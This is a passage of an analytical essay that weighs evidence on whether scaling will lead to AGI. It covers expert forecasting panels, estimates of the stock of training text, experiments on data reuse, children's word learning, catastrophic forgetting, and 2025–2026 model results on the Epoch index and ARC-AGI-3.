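AAAI and the London team each asked their questions once, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes these surveys, which cover 339 experts, the general public, and "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The experts include economists and policy researchers, so their answers don't represent only people who build AI.

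In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would exist. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come by 2039.

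The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. In the month the survey closed, Hassabis was forecasting AGI around 2030. The institute's strict test, which requires a majority of the panel to agree, probably explains part of this difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it because Hassabis's own definition was also demanding.

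The institute also asked panelists how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Their expectations for AI therefore rose slightly over the same months in which Sutskever, Karpathy and others were saying that something was missing. The forecasters may still have agreed with those researchers, because AI could transform the economy with new ideas or without reaching AGI. The institute asked more directly what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but it left the answers out of its published highlights.

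80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five types of experts. It finds that all five had shortened their estimates in recent years, but that none of the forecasts is especially reliable.

The panel's record on short-term questions is some reason to be cautious about its long-term forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though the test was small and this meant solving five of 15 problems.

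Something similar happened in the spring 2026 survey. The research organization METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete 80% of the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert predicted for the rest of the year had come within three weeks.

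These misses are better evidence about whether models will keep improving than about whether the improvements will amount to AGI, since a model can solve many more programming problems while its weights stay fixed after release. Still, anyone who doubted scaling because they expected slow progress on such tests should now doubt it less.

### Company researchers and academics

The surveys provide little evidence on whether people who train the largest models trust scaling more than academics do. About 90 of AAAI's respondents (19%) worked in corporate research, but they may not have worked at companies that build leading models. The overall result also combines their answers with those of academics. The 24% of respondents who didn't call success unlikely could include every corporate respondent, but the total would be the same if corporate respondents were as doubtful as everyone else.

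O'Donovan and colleagues compare AI company staff with other researchers on several questions, but not on whether AGI is inevitable. Company staff were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but they were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% against 4%). Among all respondents, 10% of those who disagreed that AGI is inevitable named hype, against 2% of those who agreed. Working for an AI company therefore doesn't seem to make researchers uncritical about AI.

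The clearest gap is between the forecasting panel and the heads of laboratories, such as Amodei, who thought there was about an even chance of his "country of geniuses" within one to three years. However, executives may be poor guides to what their researchers think. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an idea from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If that holds for AI, the researchers running the experiments may be less sure than the executives.

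If laboratory staff do trust scaling more than academics, it may be because they know more. They see unreleased models and the results of training runs months before anyone else, while AAAI acknowledges that academics are not developing the leading models because of the scale and cost. But laboratories may also attract people who already believe in scaling, while skeptics choose other jobs. Selection affects academics too, since a professor without a large cluster of chips has good reason to prefer ideas that need little computing. A survey could help separate these explanations by questioning the same researchers before and after they joined a laboratory. Selection would explain much of the gap if they were already confident when they applied. If they became confident only after arriving, inside knowledge would be a more likely explanation, although enthusiastic colleagues could have the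 same effect.

Inside knowledge is also much more useful for judging the next model than for predicting whether a long series of models will end in AGI. Someone who has tested the next model knows better than an outsider how good it is, but nobody inside a laboratory has watched such a series end in AGI. The tendency of believers to join laboratories can't explain why Sutskever and Karpathy, who had both worked at OpenAI, had doubts. But both had left by the time they voiced those doubts in 2025, and doubters may be more likely to leave.

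## Theory and experiments on data, generalization and continual learning

Some of the claims frontier researchers made in 2024 and 2025 are measurable. Experimenters can estimate how much training text remains, compare how much experience people and models need, and check what a model loses when it learns something new. Several of these measurements are relevant to the reasons given for thinking AGI needs new ideas, but none shows what AGI requires.

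### How much text there is

When Sutskever announced "peak data" in December 2024, the best-known estimate of the supply came from *Will we run out of data?* (2024), which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues had published for Epoch AI six months earlier. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, and assumed about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Multiplying those central figures gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their calculation, which allowed for uncertainty in each figure, gave 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

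Much of that text is too poor to train on. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. But a model can learn from good text more than once, so they multiplied the supply by three to five. With both adjustments, Epoch AI put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

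The largest training datasets of the time held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring them to about 330 trillion. The team's median forecast was therefore that a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Developers would reach that point about a year sooner if they trained on many more tokens per parameter than the number that minimizes loss for a given amount of compute.

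At this rate of growth in demand, doubling the stock postpones exhaustion by less than ten months, and a tenfold error in estimating the stock moves the date by only about two and a half years.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, September 2026) still cited this estimate as evidence that the supply of text grows more slowly than the demand for it. By then there was also some evidence of how demand had grown. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), over twice the 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had spent all of that on one pass of pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed about 58 trillion tokens, almost exactly what the 2.4-fold trend predicts for 2026. The real number could be lower,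 because some of the computing presumably went to reinforcement learning (RL), or higher, because many developers use more than 20 tokens per parameter.

Two years after Sutskever's talk, developers were probably still well short of using all the available data. The 2024 forecast was that a model would use up the stock at about 5 × 10^28 training calculations, or 6 × 10^27 if it was trained on unusually many tokens per parameter. GPT-6 Astra's total was about a fiftieth of the first figure and a sixth of the second.

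Other sources of text exist, but most are small or hard to use. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) describes an open collection with about 4.3 trillion tokens from PDF files. It also reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, lost 23% of its PDFs but 63% of their text by cutting off large files, so a better crawler could recover much of that text.

Private messages and closed social networks would bring the total to about 3,100 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues thought using them would delay running out of data by only a year and a half and would gravely violate people's privacy. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

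The shortage is much worse in some languages than in others. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content. If the same percentage applied to the tokens in Google's index, the index would contain less than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering. Stan also reports that the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets.

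### What rereading is worth

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text again. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, to measure how useful repeated tokens are compared with new ones. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens for four epochs, or full passes through the data. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained for one epoch on 178 billion different tokens.

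They fitted a formula to their results:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful. R*, fitted at about 15, sets how quickly repetition loses its value. When R is small, D′ is close to the total number of tokens the model reads. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of about 16 times U.

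If a developer can use a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens in Google's index, or about 100 trillion, the formula gives these results.

| Passes through the text | Tokens the model reads | Equivalent in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 4 | 400 trillion | 372 trillion |
| 16 | 1,600 trillion | 1,048 trillion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1,600 trillion |

Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a gain from repeating data, so multiplying it by four would count that gain twice. Even four passes through 100 trillion tokens would mean training on 400 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 20 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 50 times as much computing as GPT-6 Astra.

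Later experiments were less favorable to repeating data. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters and compared each run on repeated text with a run on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh data. But for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after four or five passes. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the average falls that low only well past 16 passes. In the example, five passes would yield the equivalent of 300 trillion fresh tokens by Chai and Xiong's measurement and 451 trillion by the older formula.

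The older formula also assumes that repeating training text never hurts. In about a quarter of the cases Chai and Xiong could check, a model trained on the same text more than once ended up worse than one trained on it once. Almost all of these cases involved a large model making many passes through little text.

Model size affects the best number of passes through a dataset mainly when the supply of text is fixed, as Sutskever predicted it would be. Chai and Xiong found that, with a fixed dataset, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. It hardly changed when the dataset grew along with the model.

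Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) were even more pessimistic about repeating data in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They concluded that the common advice to make four passes over the training data holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should make fewer. Their fitted formula implies that for a model with 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, repeating the data any number of times would help no more than adding about a fifth more new data. That model is more than a thousand times larger than any they trained, so the estimate depends heavily on extrapolation.

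The two 2026 papers also disagree about the value of repeated text when a model has plenty of data for its size. Qin and colleagues found that it is worth less, and Chai and Xiong found that it is worth more. Chai and Xiong suspect the method used by Qin and colleagues, who inferred the value of a repeated token from a fitted curve. Where such a curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in the estimate. When Chai and Xiong applied the same method to their own runs, the trend disappeared. Their direct measurements seem more trustworthy, but they too come from small models.

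Developers already train repeatedly on their best text while leaving other text unused. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose web text came mostly from public datasets already sorted by quality. Its developers made several passes through the best pages and through text rewritten by models, and they left out the large medium-quality pools because good text was scarcer than text overall.

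### Learning more from the same text

Training repeatedly on the same data is a crude way to use extra compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With the usual methods, more passes over the data and more parameters helped at first, then made the model worse because it began to memorize its training text.

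Two old techniques, weight decay and ensembling, helped. Weight decay shrinks a network's weights throughout training, which discourages memorization. The best setting for the largest models was 30 times the usual one. With that change, loss kept falling as models grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. Ensembling means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

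Kim and colleagues estimated that combining the two techniques could match the best result of the usual methods with 5.17 times less data. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every question. But when they trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the benefit.

In a follow-up, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each web document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. Training on the rewrites together with the originals lowered loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as having 1.48 times the data would. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text raised that multiple to 1.64. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting an explanation of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

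Some of these gains may come from knowledge that the original documents lacked, because Llama 3.1, which wrote the rewrites and explanations, had learned from far more than 200 million tokens. The researchers argued that this was not the whole explanation, partly because more capable student models gained more from the synthetic text. Training the rewriter on only the same 200 million tokens would be the cleanest test, but a model trained on so little text can't follow instructions to rewrite documents.

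NVIDIA's researchers used rewriting on a far larger scale for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), producing 2.1 trillion new tokens by having a model reword good but not excellent web pages. They also translated pages into English, and noticed only after training had begun that their quality filter was giving high scores to translated advertisements and everyday chatter. Qin and colleagues doubt that rewriting helps large models much, and their extrapolation suggests that it stops being useful at around 7 billion parameters. But their rewriter had only 1.7 billion, and a better one might produce more useful text.

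Even if the fivefold saving held for the largest models, it would cover less than two years of growth at the historical rate. Kim and colleagues predicted that the saving would persist as data grew, but DeepSeek-V4's dataset is 160,000 times larger than the one on which they measured it.

The evidence on data supports the main premise of Sutskever's 2024 argument. Kim and colleagues put the growth of web text at about 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining was growing fourfold a year. The evidence weakens the stronger reading, that developers had already used all the available data. A member of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team predicted a series of gains in data efficiency, and the evidence gives this some support, though so far mainly in small models. It does not bear on the claims about AGI, because the amount of available text does not determine whether a model can learn a job after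 release.

### Words for a child, tokens for a model

Sutskever later complained that models need too much data, however much is available. For language, estimates of how many words people hear support him. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with an upper bound of 30 to 40 million by the age of three. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), a report on a contest to train models on small amounts of text, gives a figure of under 100 million words by age 13. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million by college age.

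DeepSeek-V4's 32 trillion training tokens would be roughly 26 trillion words if they were all English. That is about 260,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard and 73,000 times what a college student has heard or read. The estimates for people are rough, but the gap would still be very large if they were off by a factor of two or three.

One objection is that children also see, touch and smell what people are talking about. A child who hears "careful, it's hot" may be looking at a pan, while a model gets only the words. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of six months and three years. As the amount of text grew, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less on word meanings and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. This is consistent with the objection, because one would expect the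 missing sensory information to matter most for word meanings and knowledge of the world.

However, sight can't account for most of the gap. The BabyLM researchers point out that blind children learn language largely without trouble, although they also cite work linking sight to faster learning. Blind children still have touch, hearing and other people. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* reviews the argument that children learn through social interaction, with immediate feedback and inborn tendencies such as a readiness to find hierarchical structure in sentences. A parent who answers a child's question is choosing training data to suit that child, while a model trained on web pages gets text that wasn't written in response to it.

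The point about inborn tendencies is the evolution objection again. Nobody has a good way to measure in tokens what a child inherits, so we can't determine from the ratio of 260,000 whether people have a better learning method, as Sutskever suspected, or a better starting point.

A model also learns far more than a child does. DeepSeek-V4's training data included scientific papers, computer code and many languages, and no 13-year-old could pass examinations in all of them. Dividing the number of words by the amount learned would make the gap much smaller but would not close it, because models trained on child-sized amounts of text don't catch up with children even on simple things. According to *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, even the best entries in the BabyLM contest failed to produce and understand basic questions, which children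 can do by age two. They failed even though the contest, which limited the amount of text, let them train on it any number of times.

Frank's own study suggests where part of the gap comes from. He used parents' reports on which words 1,841 children could say at different ages, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In a simple theory of word learning, each hearing of a word adds to a total, and the child can say the word once the total is high enough. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power κ. If every hearing counts equally, κ is 1 and doubling the age doubles the odds. The measured values of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3, and even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

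As children get older, they learn more from each time they hear a word. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ stayed close to 1. Each doubling of the data reduced their remaining error by about the same proportion, as it does for larger models that follow the scaling law.

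Frank gives two explanations for the children's acceleration. Their memory and processing speed improve as their brains mature, and they use the language they already know to work out new words. The second explanation fits the view that people learn new skills quickly by building on old ones. If it is the main cause, a model with extensive prior knowledge might also learn new words quickly, and Frank allows that models may acquire this ability through training aimed at learning to learn. His evidence is statistical and he used small models, so it doesn't rule out this ability in large ones.

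These findings support Sutskever's observation that people learn language from far less data than models do, but they don't settle whether his explanation is right. They also don't refute Amodei, who accepted the gap but guessed that it didn't matter. A developer pays to pretrain a model once and can then run as many copies as customers want, so an inefficient learner may still be a good investment. The inefficiency is a problem when data is scarce, as with a company's unwritten habits or a disease with 40 known patients. Whether AGI must learn well in such cases depends on how one defines AGI.

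### How far training on one thing helps with another

Sutskever worried that a model trained on one kind of task does badly on others. In one controlled test of generalization, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of a model's English training text with Python code. They kept the model at 4.2 billion parameters and the training data at 84 billion tokens, tried ten mixtures, and tested the models only on tasks in ordinary language. They found that adding code could double the effective amount of data, so a developer with 42 billion tokens of English could add 42 billion tokens of Python and do about as well as with 84 billion tokens of English.

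This is real transfer, since none of the test questions involved programming. It may come from skills that code and English both require, such as keeping track of names and carrying out steps in order. But an average over many language tasks doesn't show what the model learned from code, or whether it could apply that learning to something unlike either code or English.

The 2026 experiment with rewritten documents tested generalization to tasks closer to the training task. Kim and colleagues chose their training settings only by how well the models predicted web text, then gave the models multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physical situations. The rewrites raised average accuracy by 5 percentage points, and the documents with inserted explanations raised it by 9. So learning to predict text better also helped the models answer questions that the researchers had not used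 to choose the settings.

Both experiments weaken any claim that models learn only the exact thing they practice. But Sutskever was comparing models with people, and neither experiment included people. To test his claim, researchers would have to give people and a model the same amount of practice at something new to both, then give both the same unfamiliar problems. The experiments also concern pretraining, whereas he thought the trouble arose when companies trained models by RL on tasks resembling well-known tests. A model could improve broadly from pretraining on code and still gain little from practicing more contest problems. These results therefore neither confirm nor refute his main claim about generalization or Amodei's reply that broader RL will generalize better.

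### Why new learning can erase old skills

Training a model on one task can also make it worse at another, which is called catastrophic forgetting. According to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), recent studies show that this is a practical problem in large language models. A network with only two weights can show how it happens.

Suppose the network takes two numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds the results. Both weights equal 1. The network has already learned an old task, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2. Now a developer trains it on a new task, in which the input (1, 0) should give 3.

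At first the network outputs 1, which is too low. The training program raises the first weight because that reduces the error. It doesn't change the second weight, which is multiplied by zero and so has no effect on the output. After more steps the first weight reaches 3 and the new task is solved. But for the old input, the network now outputs 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

The network could have done both tasks with weights of 3 and −1. Training didn't find them because it was reducing only the error on the new task, and that error didn't change when the old answer went wrong. A language model has billions of weights, many of which contribute to many skills, so an update that helps with one customer's invoices may slightly change how the model writes Portuguese.

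*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) lists three common remedies. The first, replay, mixes old examples in with the new ones. If the developer trains the small network on both inputs, it does find 3 and −1. But replay requires keeping the old data, which may be impossible if it belonged to a customer.

The second remedy is to penalize changes to the weights. With a penalty as strong as the incentive to learn, the first weight stops at 2. The network then answers 2 on the new task, where it should answer 3, and 3 on the old one, where it should answer 2. It forgets less than it would without the penalty, but it also learns less of the new task. The third remedy instead penalizes answers that differ from those of an earlier copy of the model.

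### Experiments against forgetting

Much of the recent work tries to reduce forgetting by changing what the model trains on. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote, and it may have to change a lot to make those answers likely. In RL, it learns from its own answers, which were already fairly likely, so it may need to change less. Smaller changes probably cause less forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* cites several 2025 papers that found substantially less forgetting with RL.

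A newer method, self-distillation, uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given extra material in its context window, such as feedback on a failed attempt, while the student gets only the original question. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This gives the student guidance on every token, so it also addresses Karpathy's complaint about learning from a single grade.

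*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a version of this method on programming problems, then checked whether the model had become worse at following precise instructions, answering open-ended requests and answering knowledge questions from many fields. It compared the method with GRPO, a widely used form of RL, and with ordinary fine-tuning on answers that the teacher had written in advance. Self-distillation gave the best balance between learning and forgetting. The model trained with ordinary fine-tuning learned the programming task much less well and also forgot more.

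The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is the most informative part because both methods used the same teacher, so the difference must come from how the student learned. But the experiment involved only one new skill. A person picks up hundreds of skills over years in a job, and if a model lost a little with each skill, the total loss could be large. *Denser ≠ Better* is about the limits of self-distillation when a model learns several things in succession.

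Chai and Xiong measured how much the order of learning matters when text is repeated. They gave identical models the same text the same number of times. In one arrangement, the model read the whole dataset before repeating it, and in the other, it read one portion several times before moving on. The second arrangement raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, an increase of 0.46 means that the model would give the correct next token, on average, less than 30% of the probability it would have given under the first arrangement.

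Forgetting the earlier portions or memorizing each portion too closely could explain this. Either would be a problem for a system that learns on the job, because its experience arrives in portions that can't be shuffled together beforehand.

Continued pretraining has become more data-efficient, at least in mathematics. Kim and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model on mathematical web pages. An ensemble of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than the standard method did with all 73 billion, which they describe as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. They measured how well the models learned mathematics but not what else the models forgot, so the result shows progress in learning new material but not in retaining old material, which continual learning also requires.

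### Learning from material in the context window

Putting new material in the context window instead is attractive because a model with frozen weights can't forget in this way. The stored notes in *Learning on the Job* are an example, though they helped with only some tasks.

The self-distillation experiment is indirect evidence that models learn from their context windows. The teacher and the student are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is the extra material in its window. If the student improves by imitating the teacher, the teacher must have made good use of that material.

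This also lends support to the designs that Karpathy and Legg described, because self-distillation moves what a model gets from its context window into its weights, one task at a time. The method keeps the language model and most of its training, so it would be an addition or a new training method rather than the replacement wanted by LeCun and Sutton. Its success doesn't refute them, because both had other objections to language models.

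Altman and Rafailov described models that don't learn after release, which is still true of systems with frozen weights. Hassabis's judgment that continual learning "has not been cracked" also still fits these experiments, which reduced forgetting over one or a few rounds of training. A stronger test would have a model learn a hundred different jobs in sequence and then return to the first. Testing Amodei's alternative, that broad pretraining and a long context window "may just be enough", would require a model with frozen weights to work from its notes for a year alongside a new employee.

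## Results of models released in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which reporters had known as Orion, on February 27, 2025. It is the best test of pretraining on its own available to outsiders, because OpenAI enlarged the training run but did not teach the model to reason before answering. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) compares it with the older GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model that does reason first.

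| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

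GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, which fits Sutskever's remark that pretraining makes models better at everything more or less uniformly. It answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI's small reasoning model did far better in mathematics and software repair, and GPT-4.5 cost so much to run that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025).

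Altman had announced the name GPT-4.5 earlier that month, and Gary Marcus took it as an admission of failure. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, he reasoned that OpenAI would have called the model GPT-5 if it had been good enough, so it had probably fallen short of what scaling laws implied. But Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in an interview quoted by The Decoder that the company could project what ten times more computing should bring, and that the model matched what one would expect of a GPT-4.5. OpenAI published neither the forecast nor the measured loss, so outsiders can't check Chen's claim.

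The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, provides a rougher check. On its scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In data that Epoch AI published in September 2026, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, two points above the trend line for models that don't reason before answering. So pretraining was still improving models at about the usual rate. But o1 had already scored 142.7 in December 2024, which helps explain the cool reception of GPT-4.5. By August 2025, gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, scored 136.8. That was roughly level with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had called its largest model six months earlier, though the estimate for gpt-oss-20b is very uncertain.

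### GPT-5 and Gemini 3

Marcus had asked in November 2024 where GPT-5 was. OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025, and it scored 12 points above GPT-4.5. OpenAI didn't disclose how much computing it used to train GPT-5. In September, Epoch AI estimated that it was probably less than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was putting more effort into the training that follows pretraining. If so, the largest advance OpenAI released that year didn't come from a larger training run.

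Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed on November 18, a week before Patel published his interview with Sutskever. It scored 153.1, against 145.8 for the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google didn't disclose how much computing it used for training either, but Vinyals credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. That is some evidence against the idea that pretraining was exhausted, but weaker evidence for scaling, because "better pretraining" could mean cleaner data or a better design as easily as a bigger run.

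### The index in 2026

Epoch AI fits one trend line to the record-setting models that don't reason before answering and another to those that do. The first line rises by 6 points a year. The second starts with o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year. The 11-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 took almost two years, but would take about ten months at the reasoning models' rate.

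Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record Epoch AI score of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the previous high at 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend fitted to earlier models reaches 168 in mid-November, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of it. However, 174 is just inside Epoch AI's projected 90% range of about 164 to 174, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. Epoch AI's scores also change slightly after release. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166, three points below its later score.

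AI progress did not stall soon after November 2024, although that month's reports could be read as predicting that it would. Few of the researchers had said so. Sutskever's correction of November 28, 2025, that current methods would keep bringing improvements, has held up well.

The gains also went beyond benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, down from the previous best of 240. It also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, one term of which had not changed for more than 80 years. Karpathy had complained that models were weak at code nobody had written before. These proofs were also new, although mathematics has the advantage that a program can check the answer.

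### Learning unfamiliar games

The index mostly reflects how well models do tasks of a known kind. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, made ARC-AGI-3 to measure how well models learn something new. The test is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game, but according to the foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize announced the test on March 25, and by early September a model had practically solved it.

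GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's products. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write from one move to the next. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the conversation gets long.

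By November, models from two more companies had scored nearly as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.7% for Fable 5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. It does not list the setup behind each score.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is partly right to attribute the 99.9% to the surrounding software. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed. On the standard setup, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum, so what the software preserved between moves seems to have mattered more than how long the model thought. But the model also matters. OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the official setup, which The Decoder attributes to the setup discarding its reasoning after each action. At maximum effort, GPT-6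 Astra scored eight times as much with only its notes to rely on.

ARC Prize also counted actions, which makes the test a measure of sample efficiency. Before the launch, it had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. GPT-6 Astra, on the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even if AI learned to win.

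This is close to the comparison that Sutskever's claim about human learning calls for, since people and a model faced the same unfamiliar problems. The model did better, which makes it hard to maintain that models always need far more experience than people to learn something new. But the count leaves out everything before the first move, including the trillions of words the model was trained on and any practice at similar games. Sutskever's complaint covered that earlier experience too. The result fits the rival view that a learner with enough prior knowledge picks up new skills quickly, however it acquired that knowledge.

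The replays are also relevant to LeCun's doubts about planning. In a third setup, where GPT-6 Astra could run its own code, it wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened. Together, these programs formed a kind of world model, which GPT-6 Astra corrected by acting, something Sutton had said language models don't do. The games' fixed rules and definite goals helped. LeCun's case rests mainly on settings like a hospital ward, which can't be described in a few hundred lines of code.

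High scores on the older puzzles did not reliably predict high scores on these games. An October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first ARC-AGI test, 78.1% on the second and 5.8% on the third. The setup may explain some of the drop, but the results still look like the pattern Sutskever described, in which models score well without having broader skill.

Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize declined to make that claim. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had said when it released the test that solving the test would not be proof of AGI.

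### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand some of his job to AI agents. According to Epoch AI, he chose three tasks that people there had done, and the agents failed all of them.

Epoch AI then built a larger collection of tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its staff grade the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the standard for employees on any task. At best, two Claude models analyzed a data center about as well as a contractor would.

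The two leaders were roughly tied on the capabilities index, so the gap between them suggests a mismatch between test scores and usefulness. Sutskever had begun his 2025 interview by describing the same kind of mismatch. Hong and colleagues offer some of the same explanations he did. They say that benchmark designers choose tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

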